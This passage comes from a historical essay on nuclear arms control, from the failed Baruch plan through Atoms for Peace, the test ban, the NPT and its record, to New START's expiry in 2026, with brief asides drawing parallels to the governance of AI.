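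At the end of December the commission approved a report that followed the American proposals closely. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch and his staff then resigned. The abstentions amounted to a veto, because the plan could not go ahead without the Security Council's agreement. The Council failed to agree and sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947.

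According to Wu, the talks continued for nearly three more years. The commission's second report, in September 1947, added much more detail, including rules on when inspectors would need a warrant, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948 the commission declared an impasse. The Soviets vetoed its reports in the Security Council that summer. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but this had no practical effect. Wu quotes a historian who said the talks had gone on "because world opinion would not let them stop". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners, and in November the Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work.

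### Explanations of the failure

Many historians think that Stalin would not have accepted international control on any terms. After Hiroshima he was fully committed to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not seem to fear an arms race and firmly opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up making his own bomb. This is good evidence, though Gromyko was not a neutral witness, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American. One historian has suggested that Stalin might have tolerated inspectors if America had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu calls this impossible to prove or disprove.

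The American terms would have been hard for any Soviet government to accept. Wallace complained that Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up their only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Wallace and Truman both had a point. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, later wrote that demobilisation had gone so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the plan the Americans were pressing for would have left the United States "naked".

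Better drafting could not easily have solved the inspection problem. Any inspection thorough enough to convince the Americans that there was no hidden Soviet programme would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviets to threaten their existence.

Secrecy made it harder for the Americans to judge how far ahead they were. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and Conant had said three or four. Part of his confidence came from a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He would not reveal this, so people who doubted his estimate could not examine his reasons, and wartime security rules had already stopped Bush, Conant and Szilard from pressing their case. If the United States had twenty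 years, it could insist on its own terms with little risk.

Hardly anyone knew how few atomic bombs America had. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196, but at the end of that year there were about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. American negotiators were protecting a lead without knowing how large it was or how long it would last.

Domestic politics also hurt the chances of an agreement. Truman chose Baruch largely to reassure Congress and conservatives, and soon regretted it. The fight over the Atomic Energy Act united Republicans and the military against both international control and civilian control at home. It also took up the time of the scientists, who were the most committed supporters of an international agreement. In February 1946, the press reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets, and public support for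 co-operation dropped.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, so removing any one of its causes would not have saved the plan. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have been enough. They can imagine international control succeeding only with a much more drastic change, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, the two powers having equal forces to bargain away, or their leaders fearing an arms race far more than they did.

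Baruch's vanity and the quarrel over the veto probably affected only how the negotiations failed. Secrecy may have mattered more. If Truman had believed in 1945 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within four years, he would have had a strong reason to make a better offer early, though nobody knows how Stalin would have replied. The Soviets showed some flexibility in 1947, when they proposed that the control body take some decisions by majority vote. Wu regards the American failure to explore this proposal as a possible missed opportunity.

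But a more accurate forecast might also have led to war. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals and newspaper columnists wanted to use force before the Soviet Union could get the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, called for America to threaten force. Zaidi and Dafoe think America did not strike partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the country had few bombs and poor information about targets. They judge that more alarm about Soviet progress, together with better intelligence, could have made an attack a realistic option. Taking the Soviet programme more seriously in 1946 would therefore not necessarily have led to a treaty.

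### Sincere supporters, cynical supporters and a short opening

Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that international control got as far as it did. They attribute this partly to the bomb's destructiveness and partly to a sense that ordinary politics had failed.

People supported international control for very different reasons. The consultants believed their plan could work. Byrnes wanted, among other things, to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Others calculated that negotiations would please voters and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Baruch and his advisers wanted an agreement that protected America's position, and were content to have no agreement if they could not get that one. By mid-1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, the administration had lost whatever hope it had, and both it and the Soviet government were negotiating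 for propaganda.

Sceptical and powerful men took the proposal to the United Nations, which the scientists could not have done by themselves, but they dropped it as soon as it seemed to require sacrifices. Zaidi and Dafoe still do not advise people who want to control a dangerous technology to avoid such allies. They also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office and can support an idealistic policy at little risk to themselves. Stimson made his most influential appeal for an agreement with Moscow at a cabinet meeting in September 1945, just before he retired. His imminent retirement may explain his boldness, but it also meant that he was not there to see the policy through.

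Sincere supporters also changed their minds. By 1947 Oppenheimer had decided that negotiating with the Soviet Union was hopeless, and he went to see Baruch's successor to ask that America withdraw from the talks.

The political opening lasted about six months. The consultants finished their plan, the most detailed proposal yet for controlling the bomb, in March 1946, just as the people who would have to agree to it were giving up on each other. In February and March, the spy story broke, the American diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow arguing against co-operation, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his speech about an iron curtain across Europe.

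Much of the delay was avoidable. Stimson had explained the problem of postwar control to Truman in April 1945, but the government was busy with the war and the founding of the United Nations, and few people were allowed to know about the bomb. Once appointed, the consultants finished their plan in less than two months. If Stimson had set up a similar group that April, America could have had a detailed plan before it bombed Hiroshima.

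## 1949–1970: fear of many nuclear states and the first treaties

After the control talks collapsed, governments went on building bombs. Britain tested one in October 1952, and a month later the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, which was hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Few officials still hoped for a world authority over atomic energy. Officials now worried more about how many countries would get the bomb, and over the next two decades they looked for smaller agreements that both the United States and the Soviet Union could accept.

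### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

Eisenhower (1953), in *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech*, told the United Nations that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew. He proposed that governments with fissile material give some of it to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and power stations. President Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He thought the plan's great virtue was that countries could start before agreeing on worldwide inspection, the problem that had defeated negotiators in 1946. American planners that year had wanted international ownership of dangerous plants to come before the benefits of atomic energy, whereas Eisenhower offered the benefits first.

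He presented this as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. Röhrlich writes that he was also trying to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from bombs.

When the IAEA opened in 1957, it could inspect only the projects it assisted and those that governments asked it to inspect, so a member country could keep its other plants closed to inspectors. The bank of fissile material never became important because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. By late 1956, the United States had negotiated nuclear agreements with 39 countries. Congress had opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954, under a law that The National Interest recommends as a model for AI.

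Critics say all this helped countries move towards building a bomb. In the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), American intelligence agencies counted more than a hundred reactors, mostly small research ones, running or under construction in countries without nuclear weapons. They noted that the early stages of making plutonium for a bomb looked almost the same as a peaceful programme.

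Scholars still disagree about how much harm it did. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the odds. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Nicholas Miller calls the link overstated. More than fifteen countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in the mid-1950s, and only five had nuclear energy programmes beforehand. Miller argues that such programmes attract foreign spies and expose a country to sanctions. He thinks the threat of American sanctions is an important reason Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

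Both could be right, because they counted different things. A research reactor and some trained physicists count as civilian assistance under Fuhrmann's definition but not as an energy programme under Miller's. It is also hard to tell whether civilian help led governments to seek a bomb, because a government that already wanted the option had good reason to ask for such help. The charge against Atoms for Peace seems most convincing for research reactors and training, which reached many countries before the IAEA had much power to inspect.

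### The Irish resolutions

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, first asked the UN General Assembly to act against the further spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. So many countries abstained that he withdrew the proposal. He proposed new wording each year. The Soviet Union abstained in 1959, objecting that the text would still let the United States station nuclear weapons on its allies' territory. The United States abstained in 1960 because nobody could verify the promises the resolution called for.

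In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Aiken's resolution. It called for an agreement under which countries with nuclear weapons would not give others control of them or the information needed to make them, and other countries would not make or acquire them. These commitments became the core of the NPT, but the resolution was not binding, and governments took almost seven more years to turn it into a treaty.

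### Fallout and the testing moratorium

Nuclear tests alarmed the public more than the prospect of new nuclear states did. In early 1954 an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, released 15 megatons, almost twice what the testers had expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by America, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts. In 2001 a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in America.

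Protests spread around the world. Eisenhower complained to his advisers in May 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He was interested in stopping the tests, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to continue. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own tests, which put him under great pressure to respond.

That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three nuclear powers then began negotiating a permanent ban and stopped testing while they talked. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Soon afterwards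 it exploded a 50-megaton bomb. By then France had become the fourth nuclear power.

Officials also saw a test ban as a way to limit the number of nuclear states, because a country could hardly rely on a weapon it had never tested. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, opposed an exemption for underground tests partly because would-be nuclear powers could use it. But in February 1963 analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) advised that a test ban would not significantly hinder countries seeking nuclear weapons, though it would make it easier to agree on other measures that might.

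### Kennedy's forecast of March 1963

John F. Kennedy made his famous prediction while explaining why he would not give up on these negotiations. A reporter asked whether, after so many failures, he still hoped for a test ban. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or even 25. People often repeat these numbers as a plain forecast, without the condition.

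The numbers were higher than those his own intelligence agencies produced three months later. The CIA estimate identified eight more countries with the resources to build an operational force within a decade. If all eight had gone ahead, there would have been twelve nuclear powers by 1973. The analysts believed only China had started, and that Israel probably would unless outsiders deterred it. India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany had so far kept to peaceful work. After a decision to build a bomb, Canada would need one or two years to test a first device, and Italy or Japan would need five or six.

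Cost was becoming less of an obstacle. A minimal programme that made one or two small bombs a year would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion. A serious force cost far more, and France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. The analysts expected politics to matter more than wealth or skill. They thought the likely spread over the next ten years would "almost certainly not upset global power relations", though it would make accidents and dangerous local crises more likely.

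Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had likewise told Kennedy in February that high costs and international pressure would probably stop some capable countries from building nuclear weapons. Kennedy stressed the dangerous end of the range, as politicians do when they want support for a treaty. His forecast is good evidence of his worry but poor evidence of what would have happened without the treaties. By 1975 six countries had tested nuclear devices, and Israel had probably built weapons without an acknowledged test.

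### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the two sides seemed close to banning all nuclear tests. They disagreed mainly about underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. According to a transcript on HistoryCentral, Kennedy had told reporters the previous spring that the Soviet Union might have three or four hundred earthquakes a year. American negotiators therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to a certain number of suspicious sites each year. The Soviet Union said each country could rely on its own instruments.

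The United States had for a time asked for twenty inspections a year, enough to cover about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. If there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, twenty inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one test, seven would have 53%, and three would have 27%. In practice, intelligence would help inspectors choose better than at random, and a government might not risk even a 27% chance of exposure. The right number therefore depended on how much risk would deter the Soviet Union, which seismologists could not work out.

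Bad data had made the disagreement worse. After underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The Americans presented this to the Soviets as new evidence in January 1959, and the Soviets called it a diversion. As Burr and Montford recount, the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for several years.

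The gap narrowed after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. In messages at the end of the crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wrote of making progress on arms control. On 19 December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, a year after withdrawing a similar offer. He believed he was accepting an American proposal. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four in conversation, while Dean insisted the figure was eight to ten. An aide backed Dean, but the misunderstanding left each side feeling the other had gone back on its word.

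By March 1963 the Americans were asking for seven on-site inspections a year to verify a test ban, and the Soviets were still offering three. Kennedy had privately authorised a settlement at five. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on checking compliance with AI agreements, observes that both sides' figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

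A compromise on the number of inspections would not have been enough to produce a treaty, because the negotiators had not settled how inspectors would work and Khrushchev feared what they would see. He later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". He was right that some Americans wanted inspection partly to open up Soviet society. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April that America had to test in all environments to keep its superiority. McNamara recalled one officer objecting that the Soviets might cheat by testing behind the moon.

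America and the Soviet Union broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban. America had offered versions of a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviets had refused each time. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, which Khrushchev praised warmly. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. When the negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, he ruled out even one inspection. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only the mice and not the bacon. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

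The treaty greatly reduced fallout. It did little to slow the growth of the two arsenals, since Kennedy had won the military's support by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. It also removed the most visible reason for public protest, and Kimball and Boese think this weakened the pressure for a full ban. France and China refused to sign.

### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

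China had been Kennedy's main worry about proliferation. His advisers hoped that a test ban would isolate China, and they considered military action against its nuclear plants. In Moscow the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, raised the danger with Khrushchev, who replied that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October.

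Johnson responded by appointing ten outside advisers under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. Officials disagreed about whether anyone could stop nuclear weapons from spreading further and whether doing so was worth the sacrifices. One tempting alternative was to let India or Japan acquire nuclear weapons as a counterweight to China.

Gilpatric's group, formally the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, rejected that idea in January 1965. Its members had begun with different opinions but agreed unanimously that any further spread of nuclear weapons would harm the United States, even if the new nuclear powers were friendly. They thought an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to want one, and that Germany could then hardly be expected to abstain. They warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" and that new weapons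 programmes might begin within months.

They admitted that a major effort might fail, but thought even partial success would justify the cost. They were unusually specific about that cost:

- America should press allies as well as rivals to join a nonproliferation treaty, and should not wait for agreement on nuclear arrangements within NATO.
- It should prepare economic penalties severe enough to make a country reverse a decision to build the bomb.
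- It should offer India credible protection against nuclear attack, along with help for prestigious scientific projects that had nothing to do with weapons.
- It should seek a full test ban, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, and cuts of perhaps 30% in American and Soviet strategic forces.

The committee could not agree about West Germany. America had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles that several NATO countries would run together. Some members thought that without a force like this, West Germany might build its own bomb. Others thought that consulting the Germans about nuclear strategy would be enough, or that America could threaten to withdraw its troops.

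In *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*, Johnson publicly thanked the members for their "patient and searching counsel". He then kept their report secret and never issued the order they had drafted to carry it out. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) nominates it as the most important American nuclear report to have received so little notice. No further country tested a nuclear device until India did in 1974, so the danger was less immediate than the committee feared, though its warning may have helped reduce that danger. Johnson did follow the committee's first recommendation and pursue a treaty.

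### What the NPT required

The main obstacle was the Multilateral Force. The United States saw it as a way to satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb. The Soviet Union, which had lost more than twenty million people in the war with Germany, saw it as a step towards a German bomb. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, calls the agreement that settled this question between 1964 and 1966 critical but often overlooked. The United States gave up the force and set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which its NATO allies could discuss strategy. American weapons stayed in Europe under American control, and the treaty did not mention them.

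That agreement made the first two articles possible. Under Article I, countries with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help countries without them make any. Under Article II, the other countries promise not to receive, make or seek help in making them. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

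Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and forbids any member to export such material or specialised equipment to them without safeguards. The negotiators argued about this for more than a year after they had settled the German question. West Germany, Italy and their partners already had their own inspectors under Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and disliked having to accept IAEA inspectors too. *Intelligence Memorandum* (1967), an American paper from that February, describes the Soviets as reluctant even to submit an incomplete draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The final text allowed countries to make agreements with the IAEA as a group, so that Euratom could keep a role.

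The inspections were much weaker than anything proposed in 1946. The IAEA would check records of the material that countries declared, and national governments would still own the plants. The article imposed no inspections on the nuclear powers, though Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to inspectors.

Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. It put the bargain of Atoms for Peace into a treaty and kept its main weakness, which was that a country could lawfully acquire much of what it would need for a bomb. Röhrlich notes that most later proliferation crises were about where peaceful activity ended, and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

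Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. India, Sweden and other countries without nuclear weapons had wanted more definite commitments from the nuclear powers, but the treaty set no deadline and required no reductions. It did provide for a conference every five years where they could raise complaints. India refused to sign. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Any member could withdraw with three months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

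### Why the two rivals cooperated

Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, which explains why a treaty was possible but not why they took until 1968 to conclude one. State Department analysts recognised this shared interest in 1958. In 1962 William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told McNamara that America could trust the Soviet Union to keep a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, because spreading them was against Soviet interests (letter attached to Conger (1962), *Memorandum from Conger to Brubeck, September 27*). That November Kennedy approved talks with Moscow on such an agreement (Bundy (1962), *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*). But when Harriman raised proliferation in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev showed no interest.

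The German question explains the timing better. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed the Multilateral Force, and negotiations moved quickly once the Americans dropped it. The force was easier to give up than it looks, because Kennedy had said in 1963 that it was not essential to American security, and America's allies were never very enthusiastic about it. Johnson gave up a troubled project and got Soviet agreement to NATO's existing arrangements in return.

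Mutual vulnerability, the knowledge that each side could devastate the other, is a more doubtful explanation. The Cuban crisis frightened both leaders, and their letters to each other afterwards restarted the test ban talks. But the two sides were far from equal in 1963. McNamara favoured a full test ban partly because it would preserve an American lead, and Khrushchev rejected inspectors partly to hide Soviet weakness. Fear of war made both governments want an agreement, but it did not resolve their dispute over inspections.

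McDonnell compares the nuclear-sharing deal with the testing moratorium and with Eisenhower's failed 1955 proposal to let each side fly over the other's territory. He concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think far ahead and when cheating is hard to hide. He draws on only three cases, but the Limited Test Ban fits his last condition well. American sensors had detected the first Soviet atmospheric test of September 1961 almost immediately, so a ban on such tests needed no inspectors.

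Both treaties also required little of the countries that led the negotiations. Neither required the United States or the Soviet Union to dismantle any warheads. Gilpatric's committee had warned Johnson that other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. In 1968 Johnson got the nonproliferation treaty without the cuts in strategic forces that the committee had wanted alongside it.

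## 1970–2026: what the nonproliferation effort achieved

The 15 to 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of did not appear in the 1970s or later. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the five that the NPT recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty came into force in 1970, so the total has risen by about three in 56 years. *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*, a timeline from the Council on Foreign Relations, stresses instead that more states than ever have obtained nuclear weapons despite efforts to prevent it, which is also true.

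Counting the countries that started towards a bomb and stopped is a better test than Kennedy's forecast. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which is based on Bleek's data, defines a country as considering nuclear weapons when its leaders examine whether getting them is possible and desirable, and as pursuing them once it has an active programme. A test explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for possession, so India's 1974 explosion did not by itself make it count as a nuclear power.

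On these figures, 14 countries explored building nuclear weapons but went no further, and another seven started a programme but never got a weapon. Most countries that started a programme succeeded. Whatever held countries back seems to have worked mainly before they started one.

South Africa, the only country to give up nuclear weapons it had built, destroyed its small arsenal in 1991 to join the NPT, according to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent thousands of Soviet warheads back to Russia in the 1990s, but Our World in Data does not count the three as former nuclear powers because they never had operational control of the weapons. Brazil and Argentina abandoned their programmes before they accepted any binding restraint, so the treaty confirmed a decision they had already made.

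### Failures and repairs

India's test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and it did not violate the NPT because India had never signed the treaty. The problem was that each exporter set its own terms, so a buyer could go to whichever imposed the fewest conditions. The main suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export rules in 1978. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and France, although France had not joined the NPT.

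These suppliers became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It works by consensus, without a treaty, and each government applies the rules through its own export licences, much as governments now do with AI chips. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the rule that buyers must put all their nuclear plants under safeguards, which went against the group's original purpose.

Iraq was more embarrassing for the IAEA because the country was a member of the NPT and inspectors regularly visited to check the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, part of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. Iraq had concealed much of this work for most of a decade, though the American consultants of 1946 had thought such an effort too vast to hide.

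In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A government that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors can also take dust samples, which may contain traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone. Most countries have adopted it. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

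The next failure involved a private network as well as governments. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in several countries. In October 2003 the authorities seized a shipment of parts bound for Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February. Less than three months later the UN Security Council ordered all countries to outlaw such trade by private groups and to control their own exports.

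North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that no other country has withdrawn and that none has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because North Korea separated some plutonium while it was still a member and left before it tested anything. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but any member can still leave as North Korea did.

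Governments fixed weaknesses in the nonproliferation system quickly when the fixes required little of them. The Security Council could act on the Khan network within weeks because its orders bind every UN member without ratification. The Additional Protocol, under which ordinary governments admit foreign inspectors at short notice, took six years to agree and is still voluntary. Nearly all these reforms came after a country had exploited the weakness, so much of what people now admire in the system came from learning from failure. Governments had time to learn because none of the failures led to the use of a nuclear weapon.

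### Whether NPT membership itself makes a difference

Every country that acquired the bomb after 1970 either did so outside the NPT or, in North Korea's case, left it. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks, because governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to stay out and those that do not want them lose little by signing. Members would therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

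CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews the attempts to get around this problem. Of 13 quantitative studies, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most sophisticated attempt is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given what they could measure about it. Then they matched cases inside the treaty with very similar cases outside it and compared how often countries in the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

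One study estimated that the annual probability of a country pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% for members, or about five-sixths lower. It also found that members were less likely to acquire the weapons.

Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. CSIS describes three types of treaty member. Some never wanted the bomb. Some wanted it but joined under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. Others joined under one government, and a later government regretted joining. Only the last two types are evidence that the treaty has an effect, but researchers can't easily tell them from the first, because a government that wants the bomb will pretend it doesn't.

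Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference between countries would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. CSIS takes some comfort from this and calls their estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The comfort seems limited, because a secret intention to build a bomb would be a very strong hidden difference, affecting both whether a country joins the treaty and whether it starts a programme.

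The data are also thin. Only 17 countries ever launched a programme, and researchers must date the start and end of projects that governments tried to hide, so reclassifying a few cases can change a result. Even the number of programmes is unsettled, since the summary of Bleek's paper published by its other sponsor gives 16. The treaty probably reduces the number of programmes, but an estimated reduction of five-sixths is more likely to be too high than too low.

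The Non-Proliferation Treaty plausibly had some effect, because inspections let countries see what their neighbours are doing, which makes cheating riskier and abstaining safer for everyone else. That reassurance may well be the treaty's main contribution. Comparing members with non-members would partly miss it, because India's neighbours, for example, feel safer or less safe whether or not India has signed.

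### Alliances, pressure, cost and motive

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the political scientist. Miller, who doubts that nuclear power stations lead to bombs, gives much of the credit to American pressure. In 1976 the United States began to make military and economic support conditional on giving up nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended heavily on that support, abandoned the programmes they had started.

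Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions are more effective than their reputation suggests. If leaders consider the likely penalties before starting a weapons programme, those with the most to lose will not start. The governments that go ahead are the ones that think they can withstand the penalties, so sanctions fail to stop them, and these visible failures give sanctions their poor reputation. This fits the finding that most countries that turned back did so before launching a programme.

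Miller also finds that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. This is better evidence than the timing, because by 1976 the NPT had been in force for six years and suppliers were already tightening their rules, so either could also explain a decline in new programmes after that date.

American protection mattered as well as American threats. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies on proliferation, report evidence from Bleek and Eric Lorber that security guarantees make allies less inclined to build their own weapons. Guarantees don't always work, though, since Britain and France both built bombs as members of NATO. Gartzke and Kroenig also report a finding by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that the IAEA's technical aid makes proliferation more likely, so part of the international effort may have undermined the rest.

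Bell (2023) includes alliances around the world among the tools the United States used against proliferation, and notes that many of these tools had little or no precedent in American foreign policy. The United States therefore took on a large burden outside the treaties by promising to fight for other countries. It also had other reasons for making those promises, and they would be hard to copy for a technology that countries want mainly for its economic benefits.

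The treaty and superpower pressure may each have depended on the other. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that nonproliferation could spread widely only because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce countries that resisted, but that this coercion was practical only if most countries complied willingly in return for the treaty's benefits. On this theory, the NPT reduced proliferation substantially but would have achieved much less without the superpowers' backing. In a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the theory neglects the wider reasons for the collusion, especially Soviet fears about West Germany and the growing equality between the two arsenals. His objection is mainly about why the superpowers co-operated, and it doesn't settle how much their co-operation achieved.

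Cost and lack of motive also explain some of the restraint. Building a bomb is expensive, but Pakistan and North Korea did it while poor, so cost is unlikely to stop a government that badly wants one. Lack of motive probably explains more. About 160 countries are not known to have even explored building a bomb, and most of them have no enemy that a bomb would deter, so they should not all be counted as successes for diplomacy.

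The harder cases are countries such as Japan, Taiwan and Australia, which had reasons to consider a bomb after China's test. In The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), Miller says that these three and India began moving towards an arsenal, and that American efforts were important in stopping all but India. If so, the Gilpatric Committee was right to fear a chain of new nuclear states and right that a determined effort could interrupt it.

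This is the best evidence that urgency achieved something, but it supports a long campaign and offers little support for a quick treaty by itself. Much of the pressure Miller credits began eight years after governments signed the NPT, and effective searches for hidden plants came two decades after that.

### The position in 2026

Efforts to limit existing arsenals have been less successful than efforts to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

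New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had already lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the main limits, according to an NTI fact sheet. Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting them while the two countries negotiated a replacement, but Donald Trump declined. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) observed that the two countries had no binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in many decades.

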